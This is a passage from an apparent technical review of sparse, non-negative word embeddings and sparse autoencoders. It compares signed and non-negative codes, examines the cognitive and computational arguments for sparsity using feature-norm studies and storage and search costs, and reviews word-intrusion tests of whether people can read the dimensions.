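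A PPMI table has many zeros, but there is no reason to expect a corpus to contain every combination of themes. The theorem also assumes non-negative data, so it doesn't cover NNSE, SPINE or sparse autoencoders, whose inputs contain negative numbers.

Real photographs show how easily NMF can fail to find parts. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), reproduced the result with mouths and noses on one collection of faces. On a second collection, in which the faces were less well aligned, NMF produced whole-face features instead. Hoyer then added a direct control on sparseness, which he measured for a vector *x* with *n* entries as

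sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1).

The sparseness of a vector is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and 0 if all the entries are equally large. For (1, 1, 0, 0) it is 0.59. When Hoyer raised the sparseness of the directions from 0.5 to 0.75, the features of the poorly aligned faces changed from whole faces to parts.

Whether the directions represent parts depends on whether the sparsity is in the directions or the codes. Hoyer got whole faces even on the well-aligned photographs when he set the sparseness of the codes to 0.8 and did not constrain the sparseness of the directions. Each photograph could use only a few directions, so each direction had to account for more of the image. Word embeddings also put the sparsity in the codes, so their dimensions may be closer to typical members of a category than to parts. For example, NNSE's strongest dimension for "pear" has *raspberry*,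 *peach* and *mango* among its top words. This category covers most of the word's meaning, whereas sweetness would be a part of it.

Sparse codes also gave better features in another of Hoyer's experiments, on patches of natural scenes. The input was contrast, which can be positive or negative, so he split it into one channel for brighter-than-average spots and another for darker ones. NMF alone produced round blobs. When he set the sparseness of the codes to 0.85, it produced edges and lines, which are widely considered better building blocks for images. So neither non-negativity nor sparse coding guarantees that the features will be parts, and the result depends on how the data are prepared.

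### How the rule lengthens a code

Banning negative weights also increases the number of directions needed to represent every point in a space. In a space of *n* dimensions, *n* independent directions are enough if weights can be negative, but *n* directions are never enough if they can't. The point opposite the first direction would need a weight of −1 on that direction, and independent directions give each point only one code.

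Non-negative coefficients can represent any point in *n* dimensions using only *n* + 1 directions. In a plane, three arrows of equal length at 120 degrees to one another add up to zero, so the opposite of any arrow is the sum of the other two. In *n* dimensions, the *n* axes plus the direction (−1, …, −1) are enough. For example, (−2, 1) equals 2(−1, −1) + 3(0, 1). The same method works for any point, because the extra direction can match the most negative entry and the axes can then raise the other entries to their values.

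Unlike a signed code, a non-negative code must be overcomplete to rebuild every possible dense vector. This requirement explains very little of the length of real codes, since 300-dimensional vectors need only 301 dimensions. It also applies only if the inputs point in all directions. Count data are never negative, so the ordinary axes are enough to represent them. NNSE can have fewer dimensions than its input because it only approximates the data.

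A second result concerns converting existing codes. Any signed code with *k* dimensions becomes a non-negative one with 2*k* by giving each direction *d* a partner, −*d*:

a·d = max(a, 0)·d + max(−a, 0)·(−d).

If each dimension *d* is given a second dimension −*d*, a weight of −0.4 on *d* becomes a weight of 0.4 on −*d*. The reconstruction, the number of active dimensions per word and the L1 penalty all stay the same. Only the percentage of zeros goes up, for example from 90% to 95%, because there are twice as many dimensions.

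Non-negative codes can represent everything that signed codes can, but they may need up to twice as many dimensions. They need fewer extra dimensions if few themes have opposites. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, if a share *p* of N features comes in exactly opposite pairs, a signed code needs N(1 − p/2) dimensions instead of N. A signed code therefore saves half the dimensions if every feature is in a pair, but only 1% if 2% of features are.

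### The case for signed autoencoders

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that the drawbacks of forbidding negative values outweigh the benefits. It argues that many concepts have two poles, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A non-negative autoencoder has to split such a concept into two dimensions or leave out one of the poles. The paper shows that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each amount to one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm that favors zeros and forbids negative values. Allowing negative values in TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the *k* values furthest from zero, along with their signs. If an encoder computes 0.9, −1.4, 0.3 and −0.2 and *k* is 2, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while AbsTopK keeps 0.9 and −1.4.

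In their example of the benefit, a single dimension is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They trained the three kinds of autoencoder on two layers of each of four language models, with 70 million to 4 billion parameters, and compared them on six tasks. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied for best in one and lost seven. It won all 16 comparisons on the two tasks that measure how selectively researchers can remove a concept by switching off dimensions. One of its losses was in recognising properties of a text from a few dimensions in one layer of Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.81 against 0.84 for TopK. Because of these losses, the paper's claim that AbsTopK is superior across the whole set of tasks is too strong.

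Zhu and colleagues also used the dimensions for steering, which means changing a model's internal state to alter its behaviour. They compared the autoencoders with difference in means, a method that finds a direction by subtracting the average state for one set of labelled examples from the average for another. One layer of Qwen3-4B gave these results, where higher scores are better:

| Steering method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety (HarmBench) |
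|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 17.0 |
| TopK | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| JumpReLU | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| AbsTopK | 75.9 | 81.3 |
| Difference in means | 75.8 | 80.6 |

In both tested layers of Gemma-2-2B, difference in means was slightly better on safety, and AbsTopK was slightly better on general knowledge. AbsTopK needs no labelled examples, so nearly matching difference in means is a good result.

The comparison with TopK is not quite fair, because each AbsTopK dimension can work in two directions. All the autoencoders for a given model had the same number of dimensions, so by the 2*k* argument AbsTopK had up to twice the capacity. The experiments also provide little evidence about readability. Zhu and colleagues left out the usual automated test of whether a dimension has a recognisable meaning because others had questioned its reliability. Their only evidence for better readability is the "man" and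 "woman" example and the task scores.

### Conflicting results on real models

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison between TopK and AbsTopK with 4,096 dimensions, 40 of them active. They used two kinds of artificial data, one with evenly scattered concept directions and one with clustered directions, and the internal states of a language model, Pythia-160M, and a vision model, DINOv2. Lower reconstruction errors are better:

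| Data | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, scattered directions | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |

Signed codes did much better on the artificial data, but the design of the data made this likely. Nelson and colleagues generated each input from 4,096 concepts with weights that could be positive or negative. A non-negative code would need 8,192 dimensions to represent these concepts exactly, and TopK had only 4,096. On real states, where nobody chose the signs in advance, AbsTopK's error was higher than TopK's, by 7% for Pythia and 8% for DINOv2, though its dictionaries differed less from one training run to the next.

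The real-model results contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may be why. The two groups also disagree on the two tasks that involve switching off dimensions. On Pythia-160M, TopK beat AbsTopK by 0.381 to 0.330 on the first task and by 0.043 to 0.031 on the second. Nelson and colleagues think the first task may favour TopK because the task sets dimensions to zero, and in a non-negative code zero clearly means that a concept is absent. On a signed dimension, zero is the midpoint between two poles.

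Nelson and colleagues got their lowest errors on real states, 0.148 and 0.191, from a signed autoencoder whose encoder refines the code in five steps. They didn't try that encoder with non-negative codes, so allowing negative values may not have contributed to the improvement.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives the signed autoencoder half as many dimensions to allow for the difference in capacity. This autoencoder sets values near zero to exactly zero and keeps the rest, with their signs. On artificial data with signed features, 128 signed dimensions rebuilt the input about as accurately as 256 non-negative ones, with errors of 0.009963 and 0.009956. The paper also compared 16,384 signed dimensions with 32,768 non-negative ones on states from three places in each of two language models, with about 64 dimensions active. The signed version accounted for more of the variation at three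 of the six places and less at the other three, with differences between −0.008 and +0.022.

The signed code's match with a non-negative code twice its length is weaker support for signed codes than it sounds, because much of the longer code was unused. At the place in Pythia-1B where the paper reports the most detail, about 74% of the 32,768 non-negative dimensions were dead, which leaves about 8,600 in use. A non-negative autoencoder with 16,384 dimensions also had about 8,600 in use there. Almost all of the signed autoencoder's dimensions were in use, so its advantage at that place may not come from combining opposites.

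### Whether the two ends are opposites

The argument for signed codes depends on the two ends of a dimension forming a pair, such as male and female. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on 150 signed dimensions that were active in both directions. Two language models judged each dimension from 12 passages per end, without being told which method had produced them. They described each end, then classified the relation between the two.

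The judges agreed on a classification for 135 dimensions, and only two of these (1.5%) had recognisably opposite ends. One of the two contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones. The two ends were unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% for ends paired at random and 59% for AbsTopK dimensions. Both judges found both ends at least partly interpretable in only 36% of the signed dimensions. The judges recognised a relation in only 75% of the control items whose passages all came from the same end of one dimension, but such errors could not make a common pattern appear in only 1.5% of dimensions.

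Unrelated themes can end up on the same dimension because the training objective favors good reconstruction from few active dimensions, whether or not a person can name the contrast between a dimension's two ends. Two exactly opposite features can share a signed direction without any loss. Two perpendicular, and therefore unrelated, features can share a direction halfway between one feature and the opposite of the other. This direction captures only half of each feature's squared length, but sharing it frees a dimension, which can be worthwhile when the number of dimensions is limited. The result resembles the SVD dimension for "pear", with one list at the top and an unrelated list at the bottom.

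The audit also weakens the complaint that non-negative codes split opposites into separate dimensions. The paper examined pairs of non-negative dimensions with nearly opposite directions, where split concepts should appear. In 63% of these pairs, the two dimensions had unrelated themes.

Signed dimensions were better than non-negative ones for controlling the model's behaviour. The test compared how raising and lowering the value of a single dimension changed the model's next-token predictions. A score of 1 means that the two changes had exactly opposite effects, while a negative score means that they disturbed the predictions in similar ways. Signed dimensions averaged 0.83, random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, and pairs of nearly opposite non-negative dimensions scored between −0.38 and −0.71. A signed dimension can therefore steer a model's behaviour in two opposite directions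 even when its two ends have no theme in common.

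## The arguments from cognitive and computational economy

The claim that storing negative facts is wasteful is part of a broader argument from economy. Murphy and colleagues based their version on human memory and used it to justify all three properties of their embedding. Other researchers point out that sparse codes save computer storage and time, and neuroscientists similarly argue that they save energy in brain cells. None of these arguments supports interpretability on its own, because an economical code isn't necessarily readable.

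### The argument from memory

The argument of Murphy and colleagues has five steps:

1. An adult knows words from many domains, and one compact set of features is unlikely to describe them all.
2. Most properties apply only to certain kinds of thing. Animals have limbs and electronic devices have screens.
3. Storing everything that a concept lacks would be uneconomical. Nobody needs a record that airplanes are not used for communication.
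4. When people list the properties of a concrete concept, their pooled lists contain about 10 to 20 properties, with little overlap between domains.
5. A cognitively plausible set of features therefore covers many types of feature, has few active for each concept, and records only positive facts.

The paper reports data only for the fourth step. The data come from feature norms, collections of the properties people list when asked to describe a concept. The first and third steps rest on plausibility, and the paper's wording is suitably cautious ("a-priori it seems unlikely").

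### How researchers collect feature norms

Murphy and colleagues cite three collections. Garrard, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2001), in *Prototypicality, Distinctiveness, and Intercorrelation*, compiled the smallest. Their 20 volunteers described 64 familiar things, such as animals, fruits, tools and vehicles, by completing sentences of the form "an owl is …", "an owl has …" and "an owl can …", with at least two or three answers for each sentence.

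*Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events* (Vinson and Vigliocco, 2008) covers 456 words, of which 169 are nouns for objects and the rest are nouns and verbs for events. Twenty students described each word, following instructions to give features that would identify it uniquely, even among similar words.

The third collection, which McRae and colleagues published in 2005, covers 541 objects and is the most widely used. In *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) repeated most of it in Britain and added more objects. Thirty people described each concept online, each giving at least five properties. For each property, they chose "is", "has", "does", "made of" or a free option from a menu, then typed the rest.

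Researchers then merge answers with the same meaning, such as "lives in the sea" and "lives in the ocean", and split compound ones. For example, Devereux and colleagues count "has a long neck" as both "has a long neck" and "has a neck".

Studies that ask people to list the properties of concepts produce a table with a row for each concept and a column for each property, in which each entry is the number of people who listed that property. Vinson and Vigliocco's table has 1,029 properties, and an object has about 30 of them on average, so about 97% of its entries are zero. The table closely resembles the embeddings that NNSE and its successors aim for. But it would have no negative entries whatever people's memories were like, because counts can't be negative. If several people wrote that a turtle is not dangerous, "is not dangerous" would become another column with positive counts.

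### Where "10 to 20" comes from

The number of properties per concept depends heavily on which answers the researchers keep. Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, collected descriptions of 50 objects from high-school students. Their results and those of the larger collections give very different averages:

| Norms | Rule for keeping a property | Properties per concept |
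|---|---|---|
| Kremer and Baroni, German | Listed by at least 10 of about 36 people | 3.7 |
| Kremer and Baroni, Italian | Listed by at least 10 of about 34 people | 3.9 |
| McRae and colleagues | Listed by at least 5 of 30 people | 12.2 |
| Devereux and colleagues | Listed by at least 5 of 30 people | 14.4 |
| Vinson and Vigliocco, objects | Listed at least 9 times across all 456 words | 27 to 32 |

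The first two averages come from totals of 187 and 196 concept-property pairs. The next two cover the 415 concepts found in both collections and exclude category names such as "is a bird". The last row gives the range across types of object. That row can include a property that only one person listed for a word, provided enough people listed it for other words.

The range of 10 to 20 therefore fits norms that count a property only if at least five of 30 people list it, but not all the norms Murphy and colleagues cite. In *Compressing Word Embeddings*, Andrews (2015) repeats their argument and cites Vinson and Vigliocco's norms as having 10 to 20 properties, although the averages for objects in those norms start at about 27.

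These figures all describe lists pooled from several people. Individually, the German students wrote an average of 5.5 phrases per concept and the Italian students 5.0. A pooled list gets longer as more people contribute and shorter as the threshold rises, so it has no natural length.

Guillot and colleagues' target of ten features comes partly from this literature and partly from classic experiments on short-term memory capacity. The experiments are more relevant to interpretability, because a reader who looks up a word has to keep its active dimensions in mind together, and short-term memory limits how many they can hold, regardless of how much their long-term memory holds.

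NNSE's codes match the norms only loosely. The 1,000-dimension version has 51 active dimensions per word, several times the 10 to 20 properties that motivated it. The dimensions also differ in kind from the features in the cognitive argument, such as having wheels. The five strongest for "motorbike" appear to be about cycling, leisure vehicles, vehicle sales, accidents and lawsuits, and racing, and most of these are topics in which motorbikes come up. Murphy and colleagues contrast this with Strudel, an earlier system that extracts properties from text and describes a motorbike with words such as *rider*, *sidecar* and *helmet*. They acknowledge that NNSE can't yet model the property-listing task.

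The second step, that properties belong to particular domains, has better support, at least for objects. Vinson and Vigliocco found that objects have more features that apply only within a narrow semantic field, such as "domesticated" or "wild" for animals. Features of events, such as motion or intention, tend to apply across many fields. An embedding for a whole vocabulary has to represent both kinds of word, so the norms for objects alone overstate how domain-specific its properties are.

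How narrow a property looks also depends on which concepts the researchers included. The dandelion was the only flower in the McRae norms, so "is a flower" was a distinctive property of dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added buttercups, daisies and other flowers to avoid this. In their norms, a concept has 14.4 properties on average, of which 11 apply to at least three concepts, compared with 8.2 of 12.2 in the McRae norms.

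### Listing is not storing

People know far more about a concept than they list. Of the 30 people who described a turtle for Devereux and colleagues, 23 mentioned its shell, but only two mentioned its head, both to say that it is small. The other 28 presumably know that turtles have heads. Kremer (2011), in *A Crow's Beak is not Yellow*, gives "has feathers" as the kind of property that people list for a crow, and "has a heart" and "can see" as the kind they don't. According to *Principled connections guide semantic feature production*, people often recall that scissors cut things but tend not to recall their handles.

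Kremer and Baroni discuss several reasons for such gaps. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as the position of a door's handle or the exact way an animal moves. People also favour properties that distinguish a concept from others, either because those come to mind first or because they think the task calls for them. Vinson and Vigliocco explicitly asked for such properties in their instructions. This preference shortens the lists and reduces the overlap between domains, and the fourth step relies on both findings.

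In an influential account that Kremer and Baroni take from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, a person asked about turtles imagines a whole turtle and describes parts of it. The resulting list is then a temporary summary made on the spot. It draws on stored knowledge but doesn't show the format in which memory stores it.

The norms also predict behaviour in tasks where people don't list features, which is the best evidence that they capture something about stored meaning. Vinson and Vigliocco report experiments in which people named pictures in blocks. Interference was greatest when all the pictures in a block were of one kind, such as clothing. It was intermediate when clothing appeared with body parts, which have moderately similar features, and lowest when clothing appeared with unrelated things such as vehicles. To get the similarity scores that predicted this pattern, the researchers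 first compressed the sparse feature table with self-organising maps, a type of neural network, because they hold that word meanings are distinct from the conceptual features behind them. The experiments therefore support the use of features but don't show that memory holds word meanings in a sparse form.

Economy can also be an argument against storing positive facts. In 1969, Collins and Quillian proposed that people store a shared property only once, at the most general level where it applies. "Has skin" would be stored with "animal", and a person would infer that a canary has skin because it is an animal. On this view, people don't store facts they can infer, whether positive or negative. NNSE has no such hierarchy and stores a separate weight for each word on every theme the word involves.

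### Absent facts and negative numbers

Even if memory doesn't store absent facts, that is a more direct argument for zeros than for a ban on negative numbers. Suppose a code has 1,000 dimensions and a dog has 15 of the corresponding properties. Recording only those 15 saves 985 entries, including the one for having wheels. Those entries could still be left out if some of the 15 were negative, because the saving comes from sparsity.

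A negative number can also record something true of an object, rather than something absent from it. On a scale from cold to hot, ice could have a value of −1, which records that ice is cold. This takes one entry, the same as in a non-negative code with a separate dimension for cold. In ordinary computer storage, the sign takes one bit of a 32-bit number, so dropping it would save about 3% at most.

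Psychology has a precedent for signed dimensions. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum had people rate words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or strong and weak. A word to which neither opposite applied went in the middle. Three broad dimensions, for evaluation, strength and activity, accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. This scheme is nearly the reverse of NNSE, because it has few dimensions, a word has nonzero values on nearly all of them, and both ends of each dimension are meaningful.

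Neither kind of study can settle which picture is right, because the design of each task favors one answer. A rating scale supplies an opposite for every property, while sentences beginning with "is", "has" and "can" invite people to name properties a thing has. Still, one person described the turtle as "not dangerous", so people do sometimes mention an absence. A single mention falls below both the threshold of five used in the McRae norms and the threshold of two that Devereux and colleagues set for their published data. People have most reason to mention an absence when it is surprising, as with a bird that can't fly, and the thresholds remove the rarer examples.

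Leaving out absent facts makes a zero ambiguous. In the counts behind NNSE, according to Murphy and colleagues, a zero can mean that a word and a context occur together less often than chance, never, or too rarely to pass a threshold. A zero in the norms may likewise mean that turtles lack a property or that nobody thought to list it. A person reading a sparse code can therefore learn what a word involves, but can't safely conclude that everything else is false of it.

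### How plausibility turned into experimental evidence

Later papers present the case against negative values as better established than it was in 2012. Guillot and colleagues, explaining the criteria of the 2012 paper by Murphy and colleagues, wrote that storing null or negative features for every word "is not cognitively efficient". They cited Palmer (1977) and Lee and Seung (1999), neither of which is in the 2012 paper's bibliography. A year later, Prouteau and colleagues cited the same two works for the stronger claim that psycholinguistic experiments show this inefficiency.

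Palmer's vision paper, *Hierarchical Structure in Perceptual Representation*, studies how people divide simple line figures into parts and which groups of lines they treat as natural units. It doesn't compare the resources needed to store what a word's meaning includes with those needed to store what it lacks. Lee and Seung's experiments on faces and encyclopedia articles tested an algorithm, not people, so neither work is a psycholinguistic experiment.

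Lee and Seung cite Palmer as psychological evidence that people perceive wholes through their parts, and they present non-negative factorisation as a way to learn parts. This connection probably explains why the two works appear together. Lee and Seung also note that the firing rates of neurons can't be negative, but this is a point about physiology. Faruqui and colleagues cite Lee and Seung for another claim, that non-negativity often goes with interpretability. The work on faces is relevant to that claim, but only for some kinds of data. The claim about cognitive efficiency still rests on its plausibility, as it did in 2012.

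### Storage

The computational argument is easier to check, because storage can be counted. Murphy and colleagues describe SVD as "maximally compact", but NNSE uses fewer nonzero values for each word. Which takes less space therefore depends on how a computer stores them.

Suppose that every value takes 4 bytes, so a dense vector of 300 dimensions takes 1,200 bytes. A sparse code can leave out its zeros, but it has to record which dimension each remaining value belongs to. Two bytes are enough to number 65,536 dimensions, so each active dimension takes 6 bytes. A sparse code with up to 65,536 dimensions is therefore smaller than the dense vector only if fewer than 200 of them are active.

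| Sparse code | Active dimensions per word | Bytes per word | Bytes for a dense alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSE, 1,000 dimensions | 51 | 306 | 1,200 (SVD) |
| SPOWV from GloVe, 3,000 dimensions | 270 | 1,620 | 1,200 |
| SPOWV from skip-gram, 3,000 dimensions | 240 | 1,440 | 1,200 |
| SPOWV from multilingual vectors, 960 dimensions | 67 | 402 | 192 |
| SPINE, 4,460 dimensions | 223 | 1,338 | 1,200 |
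| SPINE, 8,454 dimensions | 423 | 2,538 | 1,200 |

NNSE takes about a quarter of the space of an SVD model with similar performance. The SPOWV and SPINE codes in the table all take more space than the vectors they replace, even though at least 91% of their entries are zero. The fourth SPOWV set would take 60 bytes instead of 200 if 98% of its entries are zero, as published, but that figure looks doubtful.

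The binary version of SPOWV saves space. Each entry is 0 or 1 and needs a single bit, so 3,000 dimensions take 375 bytes however many are active. For GloVe, the binary codes also did slightly better than the original vectors on the tasks of Faruqui and colleagues, averaging 78.7 against 76.2.

These comparisons favor sparse codes because they assume that a dense value needs 4 bytes. Andrews showed that it needs far less. He took 300-dimension GloVe vectors and allowed only eight values, or levels, on each dimension. Lloyd's algorithm chooses the levels by assigning each number to the nearest one, moving each level to the average of the numbers assigned to it, and repeating until nothing changes. Each number then takes three bits, so a whole vector takes 900 bits, or about 113 bytes, which is about a third of the size of an NNSE code.

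Andrews then trained sparse, non-negative codes to fit the same 900 bits. For a code with *k* dimensions, he allowed log₂ *k* bits for the position of each active dimension and three for its value:

active dimensions per word = 900 / (log₂ k + 3).

This gives about 69 active dimensions for a code of length 1,024 and 60 for one of length 4,096. He also tested 900 bits that each record which side of a random plane a word's vector lies on. The scores are percentages:

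| Version | Bits per word | Word similarity (MEN) | Similarity of rare words | Analogies (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 9,600 | 69.1 | 22.8 | 67.1 |
| Eight levels per dimension | 900 | 68.6 | 22.7 | 65.9 |
| Sparse, 1,024 dimensions | 900 | 69.5 | 17.4 | 52.5 |
| Sparse, 4,096 dimensions | 900 | 62.4 | 18.0 | 37.6 |
| Random planes | 900 | 65.9 | 22.0 | 53.0 |

The shorter sparse code matched the original on ordinary word similarity but did much worse on rare words and analogies. Andrews suggests that analogies suffer because programs solve them by subtracting one word's vector from another, which produces negative values that the code cannot represent. The reported sparse scores may also be slightly higher than a 900-bit code would achieve, because he assumed without testing that three bits per value would be enough.

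Dense vectors with eight levels are therefore the better choice if the only goal is to save space, but they are as hard to read as before. The random bits took the same space and had no themes, yet they did about as well as the shorter sparse code on analogies. The limit on storage also didn't make every sparse dimension readable. Among the strongest dimensions for "motorbike" in the shorter code, one began with *vehicles, vehicle, cars*, but another began with *eric, anglo, tornadoes, rt, asteroids*.

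A program that rebuilds the dense vectors must also store the dictionary. At 4 bytes per value, the dictionary would take about 1.2 megabytes for the shorter code and 4.9 for the longer one, compared with 14.7 megabytes for the codes of all 131,072 words. The dictionary therefore reduces the saving more when the code is longer.

### Searching with sparse codes

Faruqui and colleagues describe sparse vectors as "computationally easy to work with", which matters most in search. To find the words most similar to "pear", a program that uses dense vectors computes a dot product with every word in the vocabulary, and each dot product takes 300 multiplications if the vectors have 300 dimensions.

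A sparse code can be searched quickly with an inverted index, which works like the index of a book. For each dimension, the program keeps a list of the words for which that dimension is active. To search for "pear", it reads only the lists for the active dimensions of "pear" and adds up each listed word's contributions. It skips words that share no active dimension with "pear".

Suppose there are V words and K dimensions, and a share *p* of the entries is active. If the active entries are evenly spread, a search reads Kp lists with pV words each, so the number of multiplications is

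Kp × pV = Kp²V.

For NNSE with 1,000 dimensions, *p* is 0.051, which gives about 2.6 multiplications per word in the vocabulary instead of 300. For the 3,000-dimension SPOWV codes made from GloVe, *p* is 0.09, which gives about 24. SPOWV therefore needs fewer multiplications than the original vectors, even though it takes more space.

Uneven use of the dimensions makes searches slower. A dimension that is active for many words has a long list, and searches also have to read that list more often. The two invented codes for "pear", "melon", "lawyer" and "attorney" that illustrated sparsity earlier each have seven active entries. A search reads 4.75 entries on average in code A, where one dimension is active for all four words, and 3.25 in code B, where no dimension is active for more than two. In this case, economy and readability both favor dimensions that are active for few words, because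 these are quick to search and more likely to have a narrow theme.

Non-negative values also make it easier to rule out words early. When every contribution is zero or more, a word's running total can only rise as the program reads more lists. Given the largest value on each remaining list, the program can drop any word that can no longer reach the top ten. With signed values, a later list could also lower the scores of the current leaders, so the program has to allow for changes in both directions. This is a better computational reason to ban negative values than the single bit of storage that the ban saves.

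Sparse codes need fewer multiplications but don't always save time, because they require irregular jumps through memory and graphics processors are built for long, regular runs of arithmetic. Andrews met a related problem during training, where keeping only the largest values on each dimension would normally require sorting, which would have moved much of the work off the graphics processor. He instead narrowed down a threshold in five rounds, which made the computation 39 times faster.

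Recent work applies sparse codes to the long embeddings that search systems now use. The usual way to shorten these is Matryoshka representation learning, which trains a model so that the first part of its vector works as a shorter embedding. In *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025), Wen and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a small autoencoder to recode its vectors sparsely, with an additional loss that makes the codes better for separating related items from unrelated ones. They report higher accuracy and faster retrieval than with Matryoshka embeddings on images, text and combinations of the two. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* uses the dimensions of its sparse autoencoder as the entries of a search index, so that a person can look up which themes a query and a document share.

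Using sparse codes to interpret a model, however, usually adds computation. For example, the encoder that Witte and colleagues trained on prostate tissue needs about 2.9 million multiplications (768 × 3,840) for each image patch, in addition to the computation for the vision model. Researchers accept the extra computation because they want a result they can read.

### The brain's energy budget

The biological argument starts from the energy needed to send signals. When a neuron fires, charged particles flow through its membrane, and the cell has to use energy to pump them back. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated that signalling uses most of the energy in rodent grey matter. They predicted that brains would save energy with codes in which no more than about 15% of neurons are active at once. Lennie (2003) made a similar estimate for the human cortex and found a much lower limit, possibly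 below 1%.

Kuang and colleagues cite Attwell and Laughlin when they describe neural activity as sparse and non-negative under strict limits on energy. Attwell and Laughlin's estimates support the first of these properties, sparsity. If each active neuron uses a lot of energy, it is efficient to have many neurons and use few of them at a time. A code with many dimensions and few active ones follows the same principle.

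The energy a neuron uses doesn't depend on whether a person could name what it responds to. If every word in NNSE's vocabulary had 51 active dimensions, chosen at random from the 1,000 and each set to 1, the code would be as sparse as NNSE's and would have no negative values. If each dimension were a neuron, this code would also use as little energy. Yet the words that shared a dimension would have no common theme. In NNSE, similar words share dimensions because the code also has to reconstruct their similar input vectors from a limited dictionary, which saving energy doesn't require.

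Energy limits don't rule out signed information either, because firing rates can represent signed quantities even though the rates themselves can't be negative. A neuron that normally fires at a moderate rate can signal a change in either direction by firing more or less often. A pair of neurons can also do this, with one responding to increases and the other to decreases, much as Hoyer split image contrast into separate channels for bright and dark spots.

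## Whether people can read the dimensions

The dimensions of a sparse code may not have themes that people recognise, so researchers have to ask people, usually with the word intrusion test. If a dimension's top words share a theme, people should be able to spot an unrelated word placed among them.

### How the test works

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, designed the test for topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Murphy and colleagues adapted it to embeddings:

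1. Choose a dimension, rank all the words by their value on it, and take the top five.
2. Add an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. It must also be in the top 10% for another dimension, because people might otherwise reject it just for being rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong.
4. Repeat this for many dimensions. The score is the percentage of intruders that people find.

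One question for the 1,000-dimension version of NNSE was *bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet*. The intruder is "quickly", since the other words are all parts of a house. Random guessing is right one time in six (17%). Later studies used four or three top words instead of five, which raises the chance score to 20% or 25%.

People can also answer this question correctly without recognising a theme. "Quickly" is the only adverb in the list, so they can pick it out by grammar alone. Chang and colleagues told people to consider meaning and ignore grammar, but people may notice the grammar anyway. A topic can also get a low score even though most of its words belong together. In Chang and colleagues' study, one topic about politics had "taxis" among its top words, and seven of eight people picked "taxis" instead of the actual intruder.

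The top 10% rule is also weaker in a very sparse code. With 1,000 dimensions, the average NNSE dimension is active for about 5% of the words, so its top 10% includes words with a value of zero.

The word intrusion task tests one dimension at a time. Chang and colleagues had a separate test for whole documents, in which people read the start of a document and picked which of four topics didn't belong to it. An equivalent for embeddings would show people "pear" with three of its strongest dimensions and one on which its value is zero. The main studies of NNSE, SPOWV, SPINE and SINr didn't include such a test, so their scores don't show whether anyone can make sense of all of a word's active dimensions.

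Measuring a model's fit to the data can't replace asking people whether they can read its dimensions. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, and the one that usually predicted new documents best had the least readable topics.

### Results for NNSE, SPOWV and SPINE

The studies that introduced these three methods all found that people could read sparse dimensions better than dense ones. The last column of the table adjusts scores for guessing with the formula (score − chance) / (100 − chance), expressed as a percentage, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100.

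| Study | Vectors | Intruders found | Chance | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSE | SVD, 50 dimensions | 44% | 17% | 33 |
| NNSE | SVD, 300 dimensions | 46% | 17% | 36 |
| NNSE | SVD, 1,000 dimensions | 28% | 17% | 13 |
| NNSE | NNSE, 50 dimensions | 72% | 17% | 66 |
| NNSE | NNSE, 300 dimensions | 92% | 17% | 91 |
| NNSE | NNSE, 1,000 dimensions | 86% | 17% | 83 |
| SPOWV | Four dense sets | 57% | 20% | 46 |
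| SPOWV | SPOWV codes for the same sets | 71% | 20% | 64 |
| SPINE | GloVe | 23% | 20% | 4 |
| SPINE | SPOWV from GloVe | 28% | 20% | 10 |
| SPINE | SPINE from GloVe | 68% | 20% | 60 |
| SPINE | word2vec | 26% | 20% | 8 |
| SPINE | SPOWV from word2vec | 42% | 20% | 27 |
| SPINE | SPINE from word2vec | 75% | 20% | 69 |

Murphy and colleagues gave each question to three crowd workers, who earned one cent per answer, and took the majority answer.

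For SPOWV, Faruqui and colleagues gave three judges 100 questions about dense vectors and 100 about the sparse codes, covering the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set. The judges averaged 57% on the dense vectors, with individual scores from 53% to 61%, and 71% on the sparse codes, with scores from 70% to 72%. The paper's text mistakenly describes this difference as a rise in agreement between the judges. According to the paper's table, agreement rose from 70% to 77%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

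Subramanian and colleagues tested all 300 dimensions of the original GloVe and word2vec vectors, and a random 300 of the 1,000 dimensions in each of the four sets of SPOWV and SPINE codes. Three crowd workers answered each question. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one of the three at random if all three differed.

People can agree without finding the intruder. For the original GloVe vectors, at least two of the three workers agreed on 76% of the questions, compared with the 52% expected from guessing. But the final answer was right for only 23% of the questions, so on at least 53% of them most of the workers chose the same wrong word. A dimension with no theme can still have one top word that stands out, so agreement alone is not evidence that people can read the dimension.

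### A harder test in French

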